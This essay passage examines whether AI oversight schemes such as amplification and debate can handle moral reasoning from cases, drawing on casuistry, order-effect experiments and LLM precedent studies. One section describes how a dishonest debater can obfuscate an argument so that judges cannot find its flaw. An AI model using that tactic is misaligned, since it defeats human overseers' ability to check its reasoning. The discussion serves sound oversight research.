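In their experiments, splitting texts of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) among several language models matched or beat having the strongest model read everything at once on five of six tasks. It did worse at naming a masked character in a long dialogue, where clues in different parts depended on one another, much as the fishing and the threats do. But single models made many more mistakes as the text got longer, so reading the whole file isn't a perfect remedy either.

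Sometimes better instructions prevent the loss. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, Xu and colleagues had a planning model ask each worker for the *two* smallest numbers in its part, since the two smallest in the whole list might be in the same part. The planner could give this instruction because the method for combining the answers was known in advance, whereas nobody knows in advance which facts in a medical file will need combining.

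A passage may also convey a fact that no single sentence in it states. Ought's experiment on film reviews included a paragraph about a decent woman who puts up with a racist patient, a smoky pickup truck and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole praises the film, though no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve cases in which the scheme rejected a true claim.

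### Going back to the file

Workers could keep the file and ask for more detail, instead of relying on summaries. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built such a system in *Recursive Language Models*. The main model starts with little more than the length of a text and its opening words. It writes code to look up passages and sends them to other models with questions. One test required the models to examine nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 both when it read the list directly and when a smaller model summarised as it went. It scored 43.9 when it could search the list with code, 58.0 when it could also send questions to other models, and 76.0 with three levels of such questions.

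More levels don't always help. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that deeper recursion led to redundant questions, long delays and badly formatted answers.

Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that access to the full text works better than a summary. But their test questions specified what to look for, and the worker comparing the two patients has no reason to ask about a hand injury. She could have other workers read every pair of five-page parts together, in case something in one changes the meaning of something in the other. The 780 pairs would take about 160 hours to read, which a large tree could manage. Reading the parts three at a time would exceed the time limit, because each set would take nearly 19 minutes.

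Another remedy is to have several workers summarise each part independently. If each has a 20% chance of mentioning the fishing, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 89%. However, they may all leave it out because it looks irrelevant, and then ten summaries are hardly better than one. Giving them different purposes would help more. A worker who had to find reasons for the doctor to keep quiet would look for signs that the patient and his brother get on.

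The 40 workers could also summarise their pages again after a first verdict. If that verdict is that the doctor should disclose because the patient keeps repeating his threat, the workers reread their pages and ask whether anything suggests that he doesn't mean it. The worker who read about the fishing trip now knows why it matters. This seems the best of the three remedies, since it adds only 40 more short tasks and answers the complaint that workers in factored cognition report their own findings without ever hearing anyone else's. But the new question comes from the first verdict, so the workers may still miss facts that matter for some other reason.

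The comparison might take several rounds of questions and answers, and Harth thinks this is where HCH is weakest. In his simplified model, each answer improves a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, because she asks better questions as she learns more, so t questions multiply her understanding by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 0.1, ten questions multiply it by 2.6 and 200 multiply it by about 190 million. A person who thinks for years can go through thousands of rounds, while a worker with fifteen minutes might manage ten. The worker could ask the tree which question to ask next, but Harth expects that to be about as hard as solving the problem. The growth rate is invented, and a medical file may need only two or three rounds, but the model shows why many short efforts may not achieve as much as one long one.

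### Arguing over a distinction

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, deals with the summary problem differently. Two AI systems read the whole file. One claims that this patient is like the earlier one, whose doctor rightly disclosed his threat. The other responds that this man has made the same threat for ten years without any violence, and that page 143 shows he and his brother go fishing together. The judge reads the passages that the two sides cite and rules only on whether this distinction defeats the comparison. The relevant facts are now chosen by systems that have read everything and are trying to win, so the fishing goes unmentioned only if the side it helps overlooks it.

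In principle, a judge can control a very long argument this way. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much she has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. If the calculation has s simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits: 20 to locate the alleged mistake and three to check it. She can check a logical step against a fixed table that gives the right output for every input, but there is no such table for deciding whether fishing trips make a threat harmless. Her ruling on that question is therefore still a holistic judgement, though a small one.

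The rules of the debate also affect what a judge can notice. In Ought's experiment, the expert who opposed a claim could only quote from the review. Under one way of pooling the answers, the scheme accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, a reviewer was pleased that a film banned in China was reaching audiences elsewhere. The reason was the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message, but the opponent had no quotation to rule out the political message. Debaters who argue about cases should therefore be free to explain a distinction in their own words as well as point to a page.

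### Who has to find the argument?

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute. Debate also relies on checking being easier than finding. The debaters find the arguments, so debate can work if, for each question, some argument for the right answer breaks down into statements that the judge can check. HCH also needs such an argument to exist, but its workers must find it themselves, with fifteen minutes each and no view of the whole file. Harth is therefore moderately optimistic about an idealised form of debate and doubts that HCH would be superintelligent.

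Other critics think that most of the work in solving a hard problem is finding a good way to split it up. They point out that people who design a product together have to keep explaining things to one another, because a fault in one part may be easiest to fix by changing another. Ought tested this with a relay, in which people took turns of a few minutes on a programming puzzle and left notes for the next person. One participant reported that they spent much of their time catching up and repeated one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone.

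Defenders of amplification reply that its workers, unlike ordinary colleagues, would be copies of one person or model with the same aims, so designers could put great effort into a single set of working methods for every copy to use. The tree could also be enormous. If each round of training lets a model draw on two copies of its previous version, 100 rounds imitate about 10³⁰ workers, who could try many poor ways of splitting a question until one worked. The relay was also a harsh test, since each person had to continue someone else's thinking instead of answering a self-contained question. These are reasonable replies, and a tree that size could easily search all 780 pairs of parts. But the workers would still have to recognise a good split, which in the brother's case means realising that an unremarkable page changes the meaning of all the others.

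Debaters can also fail to find the mistake in an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can locate the mistake, even if both sides know there is one. Such obfuscated arguments arose unplanned in earlier experiments. In the paper's version of debate, one side splits the claim into parts, and the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first side must then say which estimate is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimating side wins.

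This protects the judge from confusing arguments. However, a correct argument also loses if very small changes in the estimates would change its conclusion, unless its supporter can find one that is less sensitive to such changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where human judgement is imprecise, since nobody should put much trust in an argument that needs many imprecise claims to be exactly right.

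### When only the set matters

Naming one distinction at a time works only if a single distinction can matter by itself. If two cases differ in ten ways, there are 10 single differences, 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets. Holism allows that all ten differences together affect the verdict even though no smaller set does. For example, a husband might keep the car keys, handle the money, answer his wife's phone, dislike her sister and ask where she is going whenever she leaves the house. Each of these could be innocent, but together they may show that he controls her. A judge who ruled on each difference separately could correctly reject every one as a distinction, and so conclude that he is no different from a considerate husband.

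A debater can remedy this by naming a set, provided the judge can read all of it. Ten short facts take a minute to read, so she can consider them all at once instead of making 1,023 separate rulings. The remedy fails when the set is too long for her to read, such as 100 incidents over ten years, each with its own background. Trying every set would also be infeasible, because 100 incidents form about 10³⁰ sets, one for each worker in the enormous tree.

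A judge can still use a long list without reading all of it if the conclusion doesn't depend on every item. Suppose both sides agree that at least 50 of the 100 incidents would show that the husband controls his wife, and one side says 75 happened. If its conclusion is wrong, at least 26 of those 75 claims must be false. Checking one claim at random then has at least about a 35% chance of finding a false one, and checking ten raises that to about 99%. But if the side claims exactly 50, one false claim is enough to make the conclusion wrong, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

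*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general rule. It gives each claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight the whole list can have under this condition is ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is. The opponent picks a claim to challenge with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is wrong, the false claims form one of those sets, so the opponent picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. The opponent can also win outright by showing that ρ is above an agreed limit.

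When claims rest on further claims through d levels, the chance of catching a false conclusion in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64 if ρ is 4 and 1 in 1,000 if ρ is 10, the value for an argument that needs all ten of its claims. Repeating the debate raises the chance, but Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people questions.

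This result favours Jonsen and Toulmin's picture of casuistry as a rope, since a verdict that rests on seven good comparisons out of nine survives a mistake in one of them. But the comparisons have to be independent. If all seven assume that the patient means his threat, the fishing trips count against all seven. A particularist would expect many verdicts to depend on a single fact in this way, and a strict limit on sensitivity could prevent those verdicts from being accepted in the debate even when they are right.

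The theory also assumes that both sides agree in advance on a rule for drawing the conclusion from the claims, such as "at least 50 of the 100". People who disagree about the husband may agree on every incident and disagree about that rule. A debate can establish which incidents happened, but somebody still has to decide whether they amount to control. That person can do so in one small task only if a page or two is enough to convey what the marriage was like.

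## Does the answer depend on the starting case and the route taken?

Even if every worker can compare two one-page cases well, the scheme still has to join many comparisons into one verdict. Good judgement at each step isn't enough if that verdict depends on which case the workers start from or the order in which they take the rest.

### Which paradigm comes first

During the Second World War, the Norwegian resistance fighter Jan Baalsrud fled from the Nazis through the mountains and collapsed, snow-blind, at a family's door. The family began to nurse him, knowing that the Nazis would kill them if they found him there. Paulo points out that whether the family should hide him seems to depend on the paradigm case. They should hide him if they start from a case in which somebody plainly had to help a person in danger, but they may be right to hand him over if they start from a case of a parent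 protecting her children.

The philosopher Tom Tomlinson expects this problem in any contentious question, because each competing maxim has its own paradigms. Strong responds by comparing the new case with several paradigms.

That answers a casuist who has thought of only one paradigm, but two casuists might choose different sets of paradigms. Both might use the parent protecting her children, while one adds a passer-by who pulls a child out of a shallow pond and the other adds a lifeboat crew who go out in a storm. Hiding Jan is very dangerous, so it has little in common with the pond rescue and much more with the lifeboat rescue. The first casuist may conclude that the family can give him up, and the second that they should hide him. Amplification can help because separate workers can compare Jan's case with every settled case in the stock, including both rescues.

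The verdict then depends on which cases are in the stock. Loretta Kopelman, a philosopher of medicine, argues that people rely on general views about what is relevant when they use cases, and that some of these views are biased. A biased view may be a prejudice or just one of several reasonable outlooks. She adds that agreement on the core cases doesn't show that they ought to be the core cases, or what they are core cases of. For example, a stock built from doctors' stories about their own patients would contain much less about people who couldn't get an appointment than about people who did.

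Bias can also enter through the description of a case. Arras asks whether stopping a patient's artificial feeding is an intentional killing or the merciful withdrawal of a treatment that no longer works. A worker given the first description will look for paradigms among murders, and a worker given the second will look among futile treatments. The paradigm can also influence the description. *Narrative and Casuistry* compares a paradigm to a gestalt, a pattern that people take in as a whole, and somebody who already has a pattern in mind may overlook facts that don't fit it. As a precaution, several workers could describe the new case before reading any paradigm, and others could describe it afterwards. Differences between the two sets of descriptions would show where the paradigm had influenced them, but not which description was better.

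### Ten small steps

The passer-by at the roadside may keep quiet about the death until the ambulance comes. It seems a small step to say that he may keep quiet during the drive to the hospital, and another to say that a friend may keep quiet on the ward. Perhaps she may then change the subject when the patient asks. Then she may say "don't worry about him now", then "he's in good hands", and finally "he's fine". Each case closely resembles the one before it, but the series starts with silence and ends with a lie. Similarity isn't transitive, so A can be relevantly similar to B, and B to C, without A being relevantly similar to C.

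Mistakes also accumulate along such a series. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If every mistake reverses the verdict, two mistakes cancel out, so the final verdict is right about 67% of the time.

The result could easily be worse. Jonsen says that casuists become less certain as they move away from a paradigm, so later steps may be less reliable than earlier ones. If accuracy starts at 95% and falls by two percentage points at each step, the chance that all ten steps are right is only about 22%. Mistakes may also all lean the same way, such as towards leniency. Ten errors of one unit each would then put the final answer ten units off, compared with typically about three if the errors were in random directions.

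Workers that are copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, which makes a whole series more likely to be free of mistakes than if each worker erred independently. In the extreme case, where the workers are either all right or all wrong together and each is right 95% of the time, the whole series is also right 95% of the time. But having more copies check the steps would not catch the errors in the other 5%, because they would all approve the same bad steps.

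A series can also go wrong when every worker judges accurately, since ten small differences may matter together even if none matters alone.

The order of the cases can matter too. Suppose people agree that a doctor should warn the intended victim if an attack is 90% likely, and should keep quiet if it is 10% likely. Seven more cases arise, with likelihoods from 20% to 80%. A casuist gives each the verdict of the nearest settled case and then adds it to the settled cases, much as Jonsen allows a marginal case to become a paradigm:

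| Likelihood of attack | Cases arrive from lowest to highest | Cases arrive from highest to lowest | Compared only with the original two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Keep quiet | Tie | Keep quiet |
| 30% | Keep quiet | Warn | Keep quiet |
| 40% | Keep quiet | Warn | Keep quiet |
| 50% | Keep quiet | Warn | Tie |
| 60% | Keep quiet | Warn | Warn |
| 70% | Keep quiet | Warn | Warn |
| 80% | Tie | Warn | Warn |

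Five of the seven cases receive opposite verdicts in the two orders, even though the casuist measures every distance correctly. Comparing each case directly with the original paradigms removes the effect. A tree of workers can do this easily, since seven people can make the comparisons at the same time without waiting for a neighbouring verdict. But casuists use intermediate cases because it is often hard to compare a new case with a distant paradigm, and a direct comparison may be less accurate than any single step in the series.

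### Probable opinions

Catholic casuists had to decide what people should do when respected authors disagreed. In 1577 the Dominican theologian Bartolomé de Medina proposed that a person may follow an opinion that is probable, in the casuists' old sense of the word, even if the opposite opinion is more probable. This view became known as probabilism. Probabilists wanted to spare people from obligations that might not exist, since they thought a doubtful law did not bind. They also set limits. For example, someone who might not have repaid a debt couldn't use a probable opinion to keep the money.

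Critics thought this made it far too easy to find permission. In Pascal's *The Provincial Letters*, an amiable Jesuit explains the doctrine to an increasingly alarmed visitor. The Jesuit says that a single serious scholar can make an opinion probable, and that when two scholars disagree, a person may follow whichever opinion suits him.

One ruling the Jesuit admires concerns murderers who take refuge in churches. Pope Gregory XIV had decided that assassins did not deserve this protection. The casuists interpreted "assassin" as someone who takes money to kill. People who killed treacherously but without pay, "merely to oblige their friends" in the translator's words, were therefore not assassins and could keep their sanctuary. The two kinds of killer do differ in whether they were paid, but it is hard to see why that should decide which of them the church protects.

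Pascal's Jesuit also describes how a new opinion becomes safe to follow. A scholar publishes it, and if the Church hasn't condemned it after some years, the casuists take that as approval. Pascal was writing satire in defense of the Jesuits' opponents and chose examples that would shock, so his account may be exaggerated. But the same thing could happen in any collection of cases that grows by adding its own verdicts. A doubtful ruling becomes a settled case because nobody challenged it, and later casuists then reason from it.

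The Church also eventually stopped tolerating laxism, the view that even a slightly probable opinion is enough to excuse an act. Pope Alexander VII condemned Pascal's letters in 1657, but within a decade he condemned lax propositions himself, and Innocent XI condemned more in 1679.

In *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Jonsen and Toulmin argue that Pascal exposed an abuse of the method and that his examples don't discredit careful reasoning from cases. Tomlinson, drawing on J. P. Sommerville, adds that the worst rulings came from treating principles too rigidly rather than too flexibly. The ruling on assassins fits this explanation, because a casuist who couldn't admit an exception to the Pope's decree could still redefine one of its words.

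The defence is fair to the method of comparison, which doesn't require anyone to follow the most convenient opinion. Probabilism is an additional rule about what to do when comparisons give different answers. But casuistry, as Jonsen describes it, relies on practical wisdom to decide which differences are relevant, and this offers little protection against someone looking for an excuse.

Requiring several independent opinions instead of one makes it much less likely that a wrong act will be permitted. Suppose 20 casuists consider a wrong act, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly permitting it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one permits it is about 64%, but the chance that at least five do is about 0.3%. Many probabilists did look for five or six learned theologians who had reached an opinion independently, and didn't count authors who merely repeated others.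 A scheme for amplification needs a similar safeguard. If it tries many series of comparisons and accepts an act as soon as one of them permits it, it will make the same mistake as the lax casuists, even if its workers are honest.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether experts resist the influence of whichever case they read first. They gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same moral scenarios in different orders. One pair of scenarios came from the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In Switch, somebody diverts a runaway vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, somebody stops the vehicle by pushing a person into its path.

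Among the philosophers who read Push first, 73% rated the two acts equally, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. Order also seemed to affect the principles they accepted afterwards. Of those who read Push first, 46% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who read Switch first. The doctrine holds, roughly, that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Order affected the philosophers at least as much as it affected the other groups.

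A second experiment gave expertise a better chance to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two cases in random order, Switch and either Push or Drop, and rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim into the vehicle's path. Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

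| Share who rated the two acts equally | Switch read first | Switch read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among the ethics specialists may be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that they were more stable than anyone else. Philosophers who said they already had a firm opinion about the trolley problem were no more stable either, and the instruction to reflect did not detectably change the effect of order.

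A casuist might reply that the first case should influence the second, since that is how a paradigm works. People who have just condemned the push may notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly for that reason. But everyone in the experiment read both cases. If this similarity is a good reason to rate the two acts the same, it is an equally good reason for people who read them in the other order.

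The experiment also supports Kopelman's worry about descriptions. Participants chose between a response to a disaster with a certain result and one that was a gamble. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people unless somebody acted. The first programme would save 200 of them, while the second had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% did when they were described by how many would die. For the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that there may be a reasonable explanation for these shifts, but they haven't found a convincing one.

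Still, two findings are less discouraging for casuistry. The effect on principles didn't reappear, since 59% of the philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, as did 62% of the rest. Some verdicts also moved much less than others. Switch's average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, whereas Push's fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. Verdicts on paradigms may be steadier still, though the experiment didn't include any, while verdicts on new cases are more likely to shift as they did for Switch.

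An easy partial remedy for order effects in amplification is to give half the workers the cases in one order and half in the other. If the two halves agree, order probably isn't responsible for the verdict. If they disagree, a simple majority shouldn't decide the case, because the result would depend on how many workers read each version.

### Making like cases match

In the second half of Jan Baalsrud's story, the mother of the family very reluctantly told the others that they would have to give him up. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The family were horrified at the thought of sacrificing Marius and could find no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, so they decided to do all they could to save Jan.

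The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar use this story to illustrate what they call moral consistency reasoning. A person has quick, opposite reactions to two cases, notices that the cases seem alike, and feels uncomfortable about treating them differently. She can then give up the less tenable reaction or suggest a difference that would justify both. She tests any difference she suggests on another case, and the process starts again. Campbell and Kumar think this explains much moral change better than reflection on abstract rules does.

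Such reasoning can correct a bad starting point, since the verdict on either case can be revised. The mother began with the danger to her family, then reconsidered after thinking about a second case. But consistency required only that she treat Jan and Marius alike. She could have concluded that a family in Oslo should hand her son over too. She kept the verdict she felt more strongly about, and a mother's feelings for her son may not be a reliable guide to how much danger other families should accept.

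Paulo thinks that consistency reasoning is valuable but incomplete, because it mainly shows people which verdicts to reject and requires a pair of conflicting reactions. His own version of casuistry therefore draws a provisional rule from each decided case. For Jan's case, the rule is roughly that a family may put itself at risk to help somebody in unprovoked danger if there is a considerable chance of doing so without sacrificing the family. A later casuist can narrow the rule only by adding a condition to it, and the new rule must still justify the original verdict. Paulo takes these two limits from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. They make casuists more predictable, but they also give early cases a lasting influence, because later casuists cannot widen a rule unless somebody overrules the first verdict.

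Much of the work of checking consistency would divide well into small tasks. Each worker reads two cases with opposite verdicts and says whether any difference between the cases justifies the different verdicts. The judgement may be holistic, but both cases fit into one task. With 100 settled cases there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500, about half the number of people in Ought's imagined tree. After somebody changes the verdict on one case in a stock of 100, workers need to recheck only the 99 pairs that include that case.

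However, checking cases in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose one doctor rightly tells a patient an upsetting truth, putting honesty above kindness. A second reveals a dead man's secret to comfort his widow, putting kindness above secrecy. A third lies to an employer to hide a patient's illness, putting secrecy above honesty. Any two of these verdicts fit a single ranking of the three values, but all three together form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them all. The cases would still pass Horty's test for a consistent case base, since no two of the decisions rank the same pair of reasons in opposite orders. A program could easily find the cycle once workers had recorded the rankings. It is less clear whether anyone should then change a verdict, because a holist can say that honesty matters more in the first case than in the third.

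Consistency checks also have trouble with small steps. In the series of threats from 10% to 90%, workers may find no relevant difference between any two neighbouring cases. If all neighbours must receive the same verdict, so must the doctors at 10% and 90%, which contradicts the paradigms. The check therefore shows that something is wrong, but the right place for the verdict to change could be any of the eight gaps between neighbours.

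Separate workers can still help choose the gap. Each could judge one of the nine cases without seeing the others, and a program could then put the change where it overturns the fewest of their verdicts. This works well if the workers' mistakes are scattered along the series. If they are all too reluctant to break a confidence, the line will end up too high, even though every verdict will be consistent with it.

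## How do language models reason from earlier cases?

Language models could do most of the work in a tree of workers, since thousands of copies can read cases at the same time. Researchers have tested them on several of the tasks involved in comparing cases. The tests mostly use legal disputes, refund requests and online comments, so they are only indirect evidence about moral cases.

### Noticing the features

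Before comparing two cases, a worker has to notice which features each one has. CATO, a program that taught law students to argue from cases, describes trade-secret disputes with 26 factors. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for these factors inside three small language models. They had other models write and label 6,992 passages of two to four sentences that expressed a factor, and 901 that expressed none. Each layer of a language model represents a passage as long lists of numbers, and Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to tell from these numbers whether the passage contained a given factor.

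Given one passage with the factor and one without, the classifiers scored the one with the factor higher at least 99.8% of the time, for every factor in every model. Zhang and Ashley also used a tool that breaks the numbers down into simpler components, and a single component was enough to pick the right passage at least 86% of the time. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of neighbouring words did nearly as well, so the passages may have been easy to tell apart. Two of the examples in the paper use exactly the same sentence to describe a company's lack of security.

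The single components also failed to separate some factors that are legally distinct. In the smallest model, the same component was the best sign both that a rival could have learned the secret by taking the product apart and that the rival had actually done so. Casuists need to separate such facts too, since a patient who could hurt his brother is very different from one who has.

If this worked on real documents, it could help with the 200-page medical file that 40 workers had to summarise. When a summary left out a fact, a supervisor could check whether the model had missed it or had detected it and left it out. Zhang and Ashley suggest a similar test for summaries of legal cases. But the test would only catch features that somebody had already listed, so it would miss details nobody would think to list, such as fishing trips. CATO's catalogue also fixes the side each factor favours, so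 the experiment doesn't show whether a model would recognise that a feature now favoured the other side.

### Finding the differences that matter

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tests models on three tasks of increasing difficulty, each with 253 pairs of invented trade-secret disputes that have four factors apiece. The first task is to list the distinctions between the two cases in each pair by following a set procedure, and every model got all 253 right. The other two tasks are about which distinctions are significant.

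In the paper's worked example, a company lost an earlier case against a former employee because it had taken no security measures. In the new case, another company has also taken none and has waived its confidentiality agreement, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. The employee's knowledge is a distinction because it helps the new company, and the company was the losing side in the earlier case. The waiver is only a difference because it further weakens the new company's position.

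A model uses CATO's diagram of trade-secret law to decide whether the distinction is significant. In the diagram, factors support broader concerns, such as whether the employee had notice that the information was confidential, and concerns support legal issues. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports a concern or issue for which the other case offers no support. The opponent can downplay it if the other case has a different factor that supports the same concern or issue. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't downplay it. Nothing in the earlier case suggested that the employee had notice, so the new employee's knowledge is significant. If the earlier employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the opponent might say that this employee had notice too.

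Some links in the diagram are weak, and a weak link stops counting if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong link to the same concern. The opposing factor then resembles what Dancy calls a disabler, except that a fixed rule determines exactly when it applies.

The second task is to analyse one distinction in this way, and the third is to find every significant distinction in a pair of cases. An answer to the third task counts as correct only if the whole list is right. The last column of the table is a calculation, not a result. It gives the chance that a model would get four separate analyses right if its mistakes were independent:

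| Model | Analyses one distinction correctly | Finds all significant distinctions | Four separate analyses all correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% | 54% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.7% | 34.0% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% | 18% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% | 1% |

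These models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved so much since then that their scores are weak evidence about current models. The gap between the second and third tasks is more interesting than the scores. Both tasks use the same rules, and a short program worked out all the correct answers, so the low scores on the third task are not evidence that relevance is holistic. The models had trouble carrying out many steps in a row, and splitting the work among copies might help. According to the calculation, GPT-5 would do about three times as well, but Qwen3 would gain very little.

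The calculation is rough because not every pair of cases has four distinctions, the second and third tasks used different pairs, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Whether an opponent can downplay one distinction depends on the other factors, so each copy would also need the factors of both cases and the whole diagram, which is still a short input.

One of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes shows how splitting the task further might help. The model had to assess whether it was a significant distinction that a rival's product was identical to the company's. It classified the distinction as significant because it found nothing in the earlier case that supported the company on the same legal issue. But the earlier rival had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supports the company on that issue in another way. A separate worker assigned to check each factor in the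 earlier case against that issue might well have caught the mistake.

The paper's title comes from the finding that models tended to write more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. The pattern held for four of the five reasoning models, though only barely for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the third task. Difficult problems probably cause both the long reasoning and the mistakes, so the pattern doesn't show that reasoning does harm, and Qwen3 did far worse without reasoning. But a scheme could use unusually long reasoning as a sign that another worker should check the answer.

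To use this method in ethics, someone would first have to draw the diagram, as experts had done for trade-secret law before any model was given the cases.

### Following the verdict or the facts

Workers who compare cases receive the facts of each settled case and its verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the facts or the verdict changes a model's decision. In one example, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts.

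Yao and colleagues wrote near-copies of the request with facts that clearly called for approval, such as an apartment with no running water at all. In others the facts clearly called for denial, for instance because the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model saw three near-copies of one kind along with the new request. The past requests were all marked "approve", all marked "deny" or shown without a decision. DeepSeek's approval rates for 65 borderline requests, under nine public policies, were:

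| Decisions on the past requests | Past requests that deserved approval | Past requests that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All "deny" | 6.4% | 32.1% |

With no past requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the new ones. Part of the pattern fits the a fortiori constraint, under which a company that has approved weaker requests should approve this one, and a company that has denied stronger requests should deny it. DeepSeek usually approved in the first case and nearly always denied in the second. Approval rates were in between for the other two marked combinations, which the constraint leaves open. The fit is loose because many of the near-copies differed from the new request on a separate point of the policy.

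But in the two combinations where the constraint would apply, the past decisions were wrong under the policy, and the model was instructed to apply the written criteria. When Yao and colleagues added a warning that past decisions might be wrong, the average effect of the marked decisions fell from 39 percentage points to 22. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29. When a search program chose the past requests and Yao and colleagues reversed every stored decision, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 25 points towards the reversed decisions. Alexander worried that bad decisions would distort later ones if judges had to treat them as fixed. Here, bad decisions distorted DeepSeek's later ones even though it was free to ignore them.

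Other models behaved very differently. The next table uses near-copies that changed only the point that made the request borderline. It shows the change in approval rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Past decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | Past requests changed from weak to strong, with no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +51.9 | −12.1 (may be chance) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +31.3 | −13.3 |
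| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +23.1 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −3.6 (may be chance) | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +36.4 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +2.3 (may be chance) | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −7.9 | −41.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, didn't follow the past decisions, which was sensible because the written policy took precedence. Casuists often have no written policy, which leaves a worker to rely mostly on the verdicts in settled cases. The experiment doesn't show whether Opus and Sol would use the verdicts properly in that situation.

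The second column is more worrying. All six Claude and GPT models were less likely to approve a request after being shown stronger ones, even without the outcomes of those requests. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, but their results don't settle which is right. The apartment with no water may help the model identify what the new guest's complaint lacks, which would be the kind of distinction a casuist looks for. Or it may just make ten minutes of hot water look trivial by contrast.

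However, the comparisons didn't make the best models more accurate. Three people who had not helped to write the requests judged 40 of them from the policy alone. Without past requests, Sol agreed with their consensus 94.9% of the time. When a search program supplied similar past requests with the correct decisions, Sol's agreement fell by 15 percentage points and Opus's fell by 20. The consensus may be wrong, since the policy didn't directly decide most of these requests. But the result shows that giving a capable model good precedents doesn't always help.

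Strong's method would show each worker a strong case and a weak one together, which might reduce the contrast. Yao and colleagues' main comparisons don't test this because they always used past requests of one kind.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on moral cases without a written policy. A model would read about the doctor who rightly disclosed a repeated threat, then decide what the doctor of the man who threatens his brother should do. In half the trials, the second story would leave out the fishing trips and the ten years without violence. If the model recommended disclosure only when these details were missing, it would be responding to a relevant difference. Researchers could then reverse the verdict on the first doctor to see how much the model relied on it.

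### Precedent and sympathy

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges read a precedent that required this proof, which supported reversing the conviction, and half read one that didn't require it. There were also two versions of the defendant. One regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the other ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

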